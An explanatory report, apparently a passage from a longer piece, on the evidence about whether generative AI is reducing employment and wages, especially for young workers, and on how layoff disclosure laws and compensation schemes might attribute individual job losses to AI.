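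If one of the three shocks had caused the fall in wages, including it in the model should have shrunk the estimated effect of AI. Instead the estimate went from −0.140 to −0.151, and none of the three shocks had an effect distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues conclude that the other shocks had probably hidden some of AI's effect. They also shuffled the exposure scores among the neighbourhoods at random 500 times, and only two shuffles gave a more extreme result. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate AI from anything else that affected the same neighbourhoods.

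The controls are rough. A bank that lends to property developers suffers in a property slump, but the controls would count its neighbourhood as unaffected. The terms for the three shocks take effect only from 2023, although the regulation began in 2021. He et al. do not control for remote work. The check on earlier trends showed no significant difference, but it covers only 2020 to 2022, and average wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had been falling since 2021.

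The timing also fits awkwardly with AI as the cause. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Baidu opened its own chatbot to the general public only at the end of August 2023. Yet the estimated fall in wages was largest in 2023 and had roughly halved by 2024, when far more people were using these tools.

He and colleagues also ran a shift-share version, which predicts each neighbourhood's exposure from its mix of industries in 2018. It also showed a fall in wages, but it failed the check on earlier trends because the neighbourhoods rated as exposed were already following a different trend. They advise caution about that result. Overall, their evidence makes the three shocks a less likely explanation for the fall in wages, but it does not establish that AI caused it.

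### Remote work in British job adverts

Henseke and colleagues added a rival cause to their study of British job adverts, and the result reversed. They used official counts of new online adverts by occupation and local area, which run to June 2026 in the 2026 version. Fewer adverts appeared for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. The gap between an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and one three quarters of the way up widened by about 13%. The estimate was negative with each of the nine AI raters.

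Job adverts for occupations exposed to AI were already declining relative to others before 2022. Employers posted relatively more of them from 2017 to 2019, but that advantage had disappeared by mid-2020, during the pandemic. This suggested remote work as a possible cause, because it spread at that time, mostly in office jobs. Henseke and colleagues measured each occupation's suitability for remote work by the share of full-time staff who worked mainly from home in 2021–22. The correlation between this share and AI exposure was 0.82.

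When Henseke and colleagues allowed remote work to have its own effect in each period, their estimate for AI went from a fall of 13% to a rise of about 10%, with a margin of error that included zero. The estimate was now a significant increase with seven of the nine raters and a very small fall with the other two, so a researcher who used only one rater could have published either result. They conclude that their data do not identify any effect of AI.

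The British data have the same problem as a table with two empty groups. AI exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.82, so one accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the other (0.82² = 0.67). Only the remaining third can help separate the effect of AI exposure from that of remote work. It comes from occupations where the two measures differ, which is also where the raters' disagreements matter most.

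Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, met the same difficulty but draw a firmer conclusion. In their data on 243 million new hires in four countries, the correlation between AI exposure and remote work was 0.77. When they estimated the two effects together across occupations, the effect of AI exposure on the junior share of hiring shrank from −1.34 to −0.41 percentage points, while that of remote work shrank only from −1.69 to −1.42. They argue that remote work makes junior staff harder to train and supervise, and so less attractive to hire. They also found that firms that had advertised remote work in 2021–22 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms that had not.

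The evidence that remote work is the cause is stronger than a simple correlation, but controlling for remote work may also hide some of AI's effect. Jobs done on a computer can be done from home, and computer work is also what language models do best. If AI is replacing that work, a measure of who can work from home would capture some of the harm from AI, particularly if AI exposure is measured badly. Lambert and Schindler simulated this and found that the exposure scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. But their simulations covered random errors, and Henseke and colleagues point out that AI raters may all make the same mistake.

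Later data may help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, because most of the move to remote work was over by 2022, while AI use has kept growing. If the gap between AI-exposed jobs and other jobs keeps widening for years, remote work will become a less convincing explanation, unless employers are still adjusting to it.

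## What the studies of AI and jobs have found

Researchers have not found an economy-wide loss of American jobs to AI. Economists disagree about why employment among people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. Some think AI is part of the reason, while others point to high interest rates or remote work.

### Young workers in payroll records

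*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million employees in total. It tracks between 3.5 and 5 million of those employees each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Only workers aged 22 to 25 fell clearly behind. Their shortfall in exposed occupations is now 19%, up from 15% in the data to July 2025.

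Even if AI caused all of that shortfall, the missing jobs would be a small share of total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. If their employment there had kept pace, they would have about 21 more jobs for every 100 they held then. The missing jobs are at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or 1.2%, of all jobs in the sample, and some of the people who would have held them now work elsewhere. A fund that started paying once AI had added one percentage point to unemployment might therefore pay nothing.

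Two patterns point towards AI as a cause. First, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, which would be strange if some shock had hit those occupations as a whole. Second, job losses among young workers were linked to how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. For each standard deviation of handing tasks over, employment fell by about 10% among 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4% among those aged 26 to 30, with almost no change among workers over 40. Working on tasks with the model showed no such link to job losses.

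Brynjolfsson and colleagues then added rival explanations to the comparison one at a time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Rival cause included | Estimated gap | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
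| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

It is unclear whether to control for education. If AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, it will do the most damage in occupations with many graduates, and controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, controlling for education removes the effect of a rival cause. The data fit both accounts, so the researchers treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

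Among young workers, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when the pandemic hurt shops and restaurants more than offices. They have since lost about 30 points, which erased that gain and left them about 17 points below where they started. If the decline were only a return to normal, it would have stopped in late 2022. This is good evidence against a temporary pandemic effect but weaker evidence against a lasting change such as remote work.

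ADP's clients may not represent the country, so the 19% figure may not apply to all young Americans. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap in ADP's records was 13 points. In the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, it was 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources agree in professional services, information and finance (23 points against 21) and disagree mainly in education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau changed the survey's weights for 2024 to reflect new estimates of immigration, which explains part of the difference.

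### Firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger studied 281,000 American firms, of which 10,433 had advertised by March 2025 for someone to build generative AI into their work. These adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of employment. From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in trend.

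A national shock in early 2023 could have produced that result if it hit the sort of firm that adopts AI. So the researchers also tracked employment relative to the date each firm adopted AI. If a 2023 shock were the cause, a firm that adopted in mid-2024 would have shown the effect about a year before adopting. But adopters did not differ from other firms in the eight quarters before adoption. Their junior employment began falling about two quarters after adoption and was 8% lower after eight quarters. A firm in trouble would probably have cut senior staff as well, but a firm might still adopt AI as part of a reorganisation that would have cut junior posts anyway.

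The timing raises a different problem, because the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. In that case, AI would pass the but-for test even though no software was yet doing the work, and the jobs might come back if the expectations proved wrong. They cannot test this idea with their data. In an experiment cited in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans, which counts against the idea.

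By contrast, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites firm-level research by Baird and colleagues that links adoption of the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

The best data on adoption come from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, the researchers could rule out any effect on average earnings or hours larger than 2%. Employers had instead reorganised work, adding tasks such as checking AI output. Early-career jobs in exposed occupations declined, but according to RFBerlin's summary of the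 paper, firms adopting generative AI did not drive the decline.

That is hard to reconcile with the American result, though the two studies define adopters differently. Adopters in the American study are the small minority of firms that hired a specialist to install AI, while a Danish adopter may only have encouraged its staff to use a chatbot. If job losses come mainly from rebuilding work around AI, the Danish comparison would miss most of them. The Danish results also go no later than 2024.

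### The dispute over interest rates

The October 2026 version of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* makes the most direct case for interest rates as a cause. It divides monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 by employment, for 22 broad occupation groups in each state. The result is roughly the chance that a worker in each group is claiming benefits. In exposed groups, such as computing, that chance is normally 20% to 80% lower than in groups such as construction. This gap grew in 2020 and 2021, shrank from early 2022, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025.

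The researchers found a large and highly significant rise in risk when they estimated the effect of AI exposure after November 2022. When they then allowed the advantage of exposed groups to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the rise attributed to the period after ChatGPT's release became indistinguishable from zero. An interest rate of 5% was enough to account for most of the lost advantage. Risk in exposed groups also levelled off after ChatGPT's release, while AI use was growing.

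The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero from March 2020 to March 2022, while the pandemic protected people who could work from home. The calculation's interest-rate term will therefore reflect the end of that protection as well as the cost of borrowing. The calculation is still a reason to doubt that AI caused the change, but this overlap makes it less certain that interest rates did.

Unemployment claims also miss graduates who have never had a job, so the researchers studied them using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had, and the difference appeared months, in some cases a year, before ChatGPT's release. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the material that language models handle well nonetheless found work faster after the release, so employers still wanted what those courses teach.

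Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the role of interest rates in a different way and found that rates had almost no effect on the gap. They used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responded to changes in interest rates before 2020. Those estimates mostly reflect industries that make and sell goods, so they may miss what happened in 2022 to software companies that had relied on cheap finance. The gap remains, though, when the researchers drop technology firms and computer occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at unexpected interest-rate announcements and found that junior employment responded to them no differently at firms that adopted AI than at other firms.

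Work by Tucker, of the US Census Bureau, falls between these positions. Tucker found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries had fallen by 12.4%. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that Tucker attributes up to a quarter of that fall, or about three percentage points, to monetary policy. Interest rates have also come down from their peak, yet the gap in the payroll records kept widening. Rates probably explain part of the early decline, but they explain what has happened since poorly.

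A weak job market can hurt young people even if their jobs are not especially sensitive to interest rates. Rodgers and Kassens, in a 2026 post for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis titled *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*, describe an economy in which employers neither hire nor fire much. People who already have jobs tend to keep them, while young people looking for their first job have trouble getting hired. Occupations exposed to AI recruit more of their staff straight from college, so a general hiring freeze could reduce young people's employment more in those occupations than in others, which would look like an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that this gap also appears in occupations that do not require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

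### What a finding of no effect can hide

Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI across all ages find no clear difference in employment. The best-known results of this kind come from the Budget Lab at Yale University. Chen and colleagues also found little difference, as their estimated rise in unemployment shrank from 1.2 percentage points to 0.2 once they used a better comparison group. They found that weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by $89 in 2010 prices, which suggests that AI was helping people who already had these jobs.

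When a study finds no effect, the effect may be close to zero, or the data may be too noisy to show it. Meng and Chen asked which explanation was right. Surveys of American workers between late 2024 and mid-2026 found that they used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and that this saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. As a benchmark, Meng and Chen used an extreme case in which employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. With about 160 million people in work, that would be roughly 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs.

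The calculation assumes that the loss in an occupation depends on the share of its working time that people spend using AI:

$$\Delta \log L_o = -\,q\,D\,u_o$$

Here *L<sub>o</sub>* is employment in occupation *o*, *D u<sub>o</sub>* is the share of its working time spent using AI, and *q* is roughly the hours of employment lost per hour of AI use. The surveys imply that an hour of AI use saves about 0.36 hours, so *q* would be 0.36 if employers turned all the saved time into job cuts.

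Suppose people in exposed occupations spend 10% of their time using AI and people in other occupations spend 2%. With *q* at 0.36, employment falls by about 3.6% in the exposed group and 0.7% in the other, a gap of 2.9 points. A study that estimates a gap of zero, with a margin of error of 3 points either way, would report no effect, even though that margin includes the gap we would see if employers had cut every job they could.

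Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison using the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. The largest value of *q* consistent with the data was 0.39, just above the benchmark. For a similar study by Bharat Chandar, one of the researchers behind the payroll results, they found a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35, so neither study can rule out the extreme case.

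The survey would probably have shown losses several times larger. If AI had already destroyed 5% of American jobs, for example, *q* would have to be around 0.8 or more. This assumes that AI doesn't affect employment in the comparison occupations and that AI time rises in proportion to the exposure scores. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results, so their limits are useful only as approximations.

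In a third data set, the official count of jobs in 686 occupations, employment grew about 0.7% less between May 2022 and May 2025 for each standard deviation of AI use, with a margin of error from −2.2% to +0.8%. Comparing all occupations at once, instead of only those of the same broad type, gave a clear difference of −2.7%. But the same calculation for 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, gave −1.6%, so attributing the whole −2.7% to AI would count an older trend as its effect.

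### Young workers after the 2001 recession

If AI caused the decline among young workers, the same decline should not appear in periods without AI. Meng and Chen checked this with official quarterly counts of jobs by industry, state and age. They ranked industries by how exposed their typical occupations are to AI. Within both the top fifth of industries and the rest, they compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. They repeated the comparison for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years just after each.

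| Change in employment | 2001 and after | 2008–09 and after | Recent years, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra shortfall of the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

In the recent period, employment of young workers ended at 0.87 times its starting level in exposed industries and 1.09 times elsewhere, a ratio of 0.80. For older workers, the figures were 1.02 and 1.07, a ratio of 0.95. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives 0.84, a 16% shortfall for young workers relative to older ones.

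Generative AI did not exist in 2001 or 2008, so a shortfall of this size is not by itself evidence that AI caused it. Whenever employers in these industries cut back, they seem to protect experienced staff and employ fewer beginners. This shortfall is unusual because it has happened without a recession. In 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that did not overlap the 2007–09 recession, the same measure was nearly always between −8% and +9%. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in both recessions but have not this time.

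Exposure to AI may not explain the decline, however. Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries within the same broad sector, and about one shuffle in eight produced a difference as large as the real one. The decline could therefore be common to whole sectors, such as finance or information, and have little to do with which industries within them are most exposed to AI.

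Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the fall in employment among young workers to reduced hiring, not to people losing jobs, as do Hosseini and Lichtinger. Meng and Chen show that this conclusion depends on how one counts jobs that begin and end within the same three months.

Suppose the support centre normally hires 40 young people a quarter and loses 40. In a bad quarter it hires 35 and loses 55, including ten of the new hires. If we count everybody, hiring fell by 5 and departures rose by 15, so departures look like the main cause. If we leave out those ten, hiring fell from 40 to 25 and departures rose from 40 to 45, so hiring looks like the main cause. Both counts give the same net loss of 20 young workers.

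In the official data, reduced hiring accounts for about 19% of the recent net job loss if all jobs are counted, and about 62% if short jobs are excluded. Without short jobs, it also accounted for 62% of the loss after 2001 but only 21% after 2008, so the recent pattern looks more like 2001. This matters for a programme that pays only people who have lost a job, because people who were never hired could not apply.

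### What has changed since mid-2025

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* cites estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024. If AI is displacing young workers, the gap should have grown as the models improved.

The shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs has grown in three separate sources. In the payroll data it rose from 15% to 19%. In the official quarterly counts, which Meng and Chen follow to the end of 2025, the extra shortfall in exposed industries was about 7% up to mid-2025 and about 14% in the second half of that year. The change was largest in the Current Population Survey, where the shortfall in exposed occupations was only 2% up to June 2025, though the data were so noisy that a gap of less than about 11% could easily have been missed. From July 2025 to September 2026 it was about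 12%.

As with the payroll figure, part of that 12% shortfall reflects growth in other groups. In the survey, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations hardly changed, while employment of young people in other occupations grew by about 8% and employment of people aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations grew by about 9%. Around two fifths of the shortfall comes from older workers doing relatively well in exposed jobs. The shortfall drops to 2%, and could be zero, if every combination of occupation and state counts equally, however few people work there.

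Young people who are missing from jobs exposed to AI do not seem to be out of work. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, 72.3% had a job in the first ten months of 2022, compared with 72.0% in the latest period. Many of them may have taken other jobs, perhaps worse ones, which is a different loss from unemployment and harder for an aid programme to detect.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were searching for their first jobs. They found none, whether they compared recent graduates with recent graduates in earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. They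 did find some sign that graduates fared worse in occupations suited to remote work.

Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, also found no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations in 2026. Meng and Chen note that this study and others using the same survey do find weakness among people without jobs who are trying to enter those occupations. Anthropic has an interest in the results of such research, but independent researchers have reached similar findings from the same data.

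The evidence that young workers are falling behind in exposed jobs has strengthened since mid-2025 because it no longer depends on one company's payroll records. The evidence that AI is the reason has strengthened less. Any other explanation now has to account for why the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and most of the move to remote work was over, and why older workers have not fallen behind in the same way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may be playing "a meaningful role" but say they cannot yet answer the question definitively.

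### What would settle the dispute

The most useful data would link each firm's payroll to records of how much it uses AI and for which jobs. ADP hides its clients' identities from researchers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot find out which clients use AI. They instead grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and by less in those with the lightest. This is consistent with an AI effect, but the states with the heaviest use may also have the most technology firms. Meng and Chen make a more modest request, that organisations tracking employment also publish the hours of AI use in each occupation, so that readers can see how large a loss each finding of no effect rules out.

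Linked records would not solve the problem that firms choose when to adopt AI. Suppose a software company has 400 support centres waiting for its product, can install it at only 100 a year, and sets the order by lottery. The waiting centres would face the same interest rates and the same fall in demand as those that already have the product. A centre's own troubles could not affect when its turn came, so the difference in hiring between the two groups would be AI's effect on a centre that uses it. Clients might still move from the waiting centres to the automated ones, which would exaggerate the difference, so researchers would also have to track total employment across all 400.

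Changes in interest rates could separate two of the explanations without anybody's cooperation. If the relationship between rates and unemployment risk in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* is right, exposed workers should regain their lower risk of unemployment as rates fall, however much AI their employers use, whereas they should not regain it if AI is the cause. Rates would probably have to fall a lot to show the difference, and central banks usually cut them that much only in a recession, when young workers in these industries tend to lose ground anyway.

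## Whether a single layoff can be traced to AI

Even if a lottery decided which of 400 support centres got the software, the results would show only how many jobs it eliminated on average. They would not identify which former staff would still work at a centre without the software. Because the employer made the decision, it is in a better position to know, and governments and newspapers have therefore mostly relied on what employers tell them.

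### What companies tell the public

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce, sorted by the reason each employer gives. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, up 160% from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). That is 21% of the 692,510 cuts announced for all reasons (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), a total that fell by 41% over the year.

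The firm takes its figures from company announcements and from layoff notices filed with state labour departments. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) advises caution with the count because it mixes cuts due soon with cuts planned for later. In November Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had the most announced cuts of any state that month, so this plan probably accounts for many of them. A company with four years to reach a target can make much of the reduction without layoffs, by not replacing people who leave.

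A few large companies can also swing the monthly figures. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report. AI's share of announced cuts was 40% in May, at most 3% in October and 28% in November. Software cannot have replaced people at such an uneven pace. The cuts blamed on AI also make up only about 1% of all American layoffs and dismissals in the same months.

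Companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because blaming AI promises investors lower costs, while blaming falling orders admits that business is bad. Critics call this "AI washing". In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, cited in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". A company can emphasise AI when it was one of several real reasons, so the survey does not establish how many of the 142,393 cuts had nothing to do with AI.

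Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut about 40% of its staff in February and wrote that "we're not making this decision because we're in trouble". An executive would want investors to believe that even if it were false. It is more useful to check whether the company can identify the work that software has taken over. Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast both recommend this, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Salesforce comes closer to passing this check than Block. It cut 4,000 customer-support jobs and said AI now did up to half of the company's work, whereas Dorsey wrote of new tools combined with "smaller and flatter teams".

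Some companies blame AI for layoffs in which it replaced nobody. Oracle cut about 30,000 jobs in March to help pay for AI data centres. If it would have kept those workers without the AI boom, AI is a but-for cause of the layoffs, even though it did not take over their work. An aid programme for "AI layoffs" would have to decide whether these workers qualify.

### What companies tell New York

Since March 2025, New York's form for WARN notices has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to a layoff. Employers that tick it are asked to name the technology. Over most of the first year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none ticked the box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. Challenger attributed 4.7% of announced cuts to AI in the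 first 11 months of 2025. At that rate, the New York employers would have attributed about 1,300 of the 28,300 job losses to AI.

The form may be part of the problem. The legislature never amended the statute to match it, and National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI must be the only reason for the layoff. Before the form changed, the state's labour commissioner, Roberta Reardon, acknowledged that defining an AI-related layoff would be a challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*.

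The other explanation is that employers have nothing to gain from ticking the box. Doing so brings their workers no aid and gives unions, journalists and perhaps one day a tax office a written admission. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all filed notices without ticking the box, although all three have talked about adopting AI tools. This may point to underreporting, but a company can adopt AI and cut staff in the same year for unrelated reasons.

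New York legislators responded in June by passing a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August, its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Another bill would give workers displaced by AI 90 days of continued work, equivalent pay or retraining, and would fine employers up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. This second bill would help workers more than a tick box does, but it would also give employers a much stronger reason to deny that AI was involved.

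### How California chose its wording

California state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes's bill, SB 951, would originally have required employers to give notice of layoffs caused by AI and of decisions to hire fewer people because of it. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the official summary of each version.

| Version | Smallest layoff covered | Notice | Link required between AI and a hiring freeze |
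|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 workers, or 25% of the workforce if fewer | 90 days | "due to" AI |
| Early amendments | The same | 90 days | "directly and primarily due to" AI |
| Later amendments | 25 workers in 30 days | 60 days | "caused in whole" by AI |
| 22 June | 50 workers in 30 days | 60 days | "caused in whole" by AI |
| July committee | 50 workers in 30 days | 60 days | "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI |
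| Enacted | 50 workers in 30 days | 60 days | No notice of hiring freezes |

By June the bill also required AI to have caused a layoff "in whole". Business groups had pressed for a narrower bill, but one of them, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, then objected that this version depended on "a fact that is nearly impossible to establish". The group pointed to New York, where no employer had reported an AI layoff. The committee's analyst agreed that AI was unlikely ever to be the only cause of a layoff. Reyes accepted looser wording, so the group's objection led to a broader bill.

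Under "caused in whole", the support centre would have had nothing to report, because weak demand contributed to its 80 layoffs. Under the enacted wording, it probably would have had to report, because AI accounts for at least 20 of them however they are counted. The law does not define "substantial part", which is somewhere near trade law's "contributed importantly". The law also requires the employer to state how many layoffs are "substantially due to" automation, and the centre could defend an answer of 20, 35, 50 or even all 80.

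The committee's version would also have made employers name the company that developed, sold or leased the AI system. The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires only the "specific category or type", so the centre could write "customer-service software". A fund that billed developers for layoffs would need to total them by developer, which the notices will not make possible. Employers will not have to report hiring freezes either. Instead, the state's Employment Development Department must study AI's effect on hiring by 1 January 2028. The notices will therefore miss reduced hiring, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the main reason for the fall in young people's employment.

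The law sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule. The California Legislature's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), a fiscal analysis of an earlier draft, gave the same date and reported the department's warning that its computer systems might not be ready. Giella gives July 2027, but according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), that is the start date of a separate law that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss people.

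Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that the penalties have not changed. An employer that sends no notice can owe up to $500 a day, but it is less clear whether an employer that sends a notice on time but leaves out AI would owe anything. The employer also makes the first judgement about whether AI was a substantial cause, much as in New York.

Connecticut's new law, in force since October, requires employers to state in their WARN notices whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change. "Connected to" is broader than "caused by" and may cover cases like Oracle's. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. The Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. This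 would extend reporting to the whole country but still depend on employers' own accounts of their motives.

### The odds for one worker

Without a reliable account from the employer, an official can fall back on statistics. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 workers in jobs exposed to AI, and 60 of them, or 6%, lose their jobs within a year. Among similar workers whose employers do not use AI, the rate is 4%. The first group would have lost 40 jobs without AI, so AI added 20. If an official knows nothing else about one of the 60, the chance that AI caused that person's loss is 20 in 60, or a third. In general, it is

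$$P = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

where *r<sub>1</sub>* is the rate of job loss among exposed workers and *r<sub>0</sub>* is the rate among the others.

American and English civil courts usually ask whether the claimant's account is more likely than not to be true. The formula gives more than a half only when the rate has more than doubled, here to above 8%. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, ruling that claimants relying on statistics had to show that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects. By the same reasoning, none of the 60 workers would win, even though AI cost 20 of them their jobs.

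The one-third figure describes the group and changes when an official divides the group differently. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 workers are call handlers.

| Group | Workers | Lost their jobs | Would have without AI | Extra losses | Chance that AI caused each loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call handlers | 200 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 69% |
| Everyone else | 800 | 34 | 32 | 2 | 6% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 33% |

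All 26 call handlers now pass the more-likely-than-not test and the other 34 workers fail it, although nothing about the workers has changed. An official could divide them further by age, task and employer, and each new group would match the individual worker more closely. But the groups would soon be so small that one or two layoffs could decide the result.

### Paying in proportion

Under a proportional rule, each worker receives their loss multiplied by the chance that AI caused it. If each of the 60 workers lost $20,000, each would get about $6,667. The table compares this with the more-likely-than-not rule, under which a worker gets the full loss or nothing. It also includes a case in which 9% of exposed workers lose their jobs.

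| Rate among exposed workers | Chance that AI caused each loss | Losses AI caused | Paid if more likely than not | Paid in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 33% | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| 9% | 56% | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,000,000 |

The proportional rule gets the total right in both cases, so companies would pay for exactly the losses they caused. That makes it attractive for charging companies, but it pays every worker the wrong amount. Of the 60 workers, the 20 laid off because of AI receive a third of what they lost, and the other 40 receive $6,667 each for a loss that AI did not cause.

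A compensation scheme for British nuclear workers with cancer pays in full when the chance that radiation caused the disease is at least 50%, and pays reduced amounts when the chance is as low as 20%. But partial payment can look unjust to the people who receive it. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that employers who had exposed a worker to asbestos each owed only a share of the damages for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Families would have received less than the full damages whenever a former employer had gone bankrupt. Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within three months.

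Proportional payment can also overpay workers when causes combine. At the support centre, AI was a but-for cause of 50 of the 80 job losses, so the chance that it was a but-for cause of a randomly chosen worker's loss is 62.5%. For the fall in demand, the chance is 60 in 80, or 75%. If an AI fund and a recession fund each paid in proportion to these chances, every worker would collect 137.5% of their loss. To avoid overpaying, the funds would have to agree on how to divide responsibility for the jobs where both were but-for causes, for example by using the Shapley value. The AI fund would then pay about 44% of each worker's loss and the recession fund about 56%.

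### Why the figure can be too low

The formula counts only people who would still have had their jobs at the end of the year without AI. Suppose 15 of the 40 workers who would have lost their jobs anyway would have lost them in October, but their employers installed AI software and let them go in March. AI cost each of them seven months' pay, but the formula leaves them out because they would have been out of work by December either way. AI harmed 35 of the 60 workers, or 58%, but the formula still gives a third. Greenland and Robins described the same gap between excess and etiologic cases of disease. Monthly figures would help, since they would show more layoffs than expected in March and fewer in October, but they could not prove that the same people were involved.

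If the comparison between the groups is fair, AI caused at least a third of the 60 job losses. The share could be higher because AI may also have saved jobs. For example, cheaper software might have let some employers keep contracts they would otherwise have lost, saving ten jobs. In that case, AI must have caused 30 losses for the total to rise by 20, which is half of the 60. The two rates alone are even consistent with AI having caused all 60 losses while saving 40 other jobs.

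An unfair comparison can make the estimate too low or too high. If one point of the 4% rate also comes from AI, because workers displaced elsewhere are spending less, the rate without AI is 3%, and the chance that AI caused an exposed worker's layoff rises to one in two. If instead one of the two extra points among exposed workers comes from the end of remote work, the chance falls to one in six.

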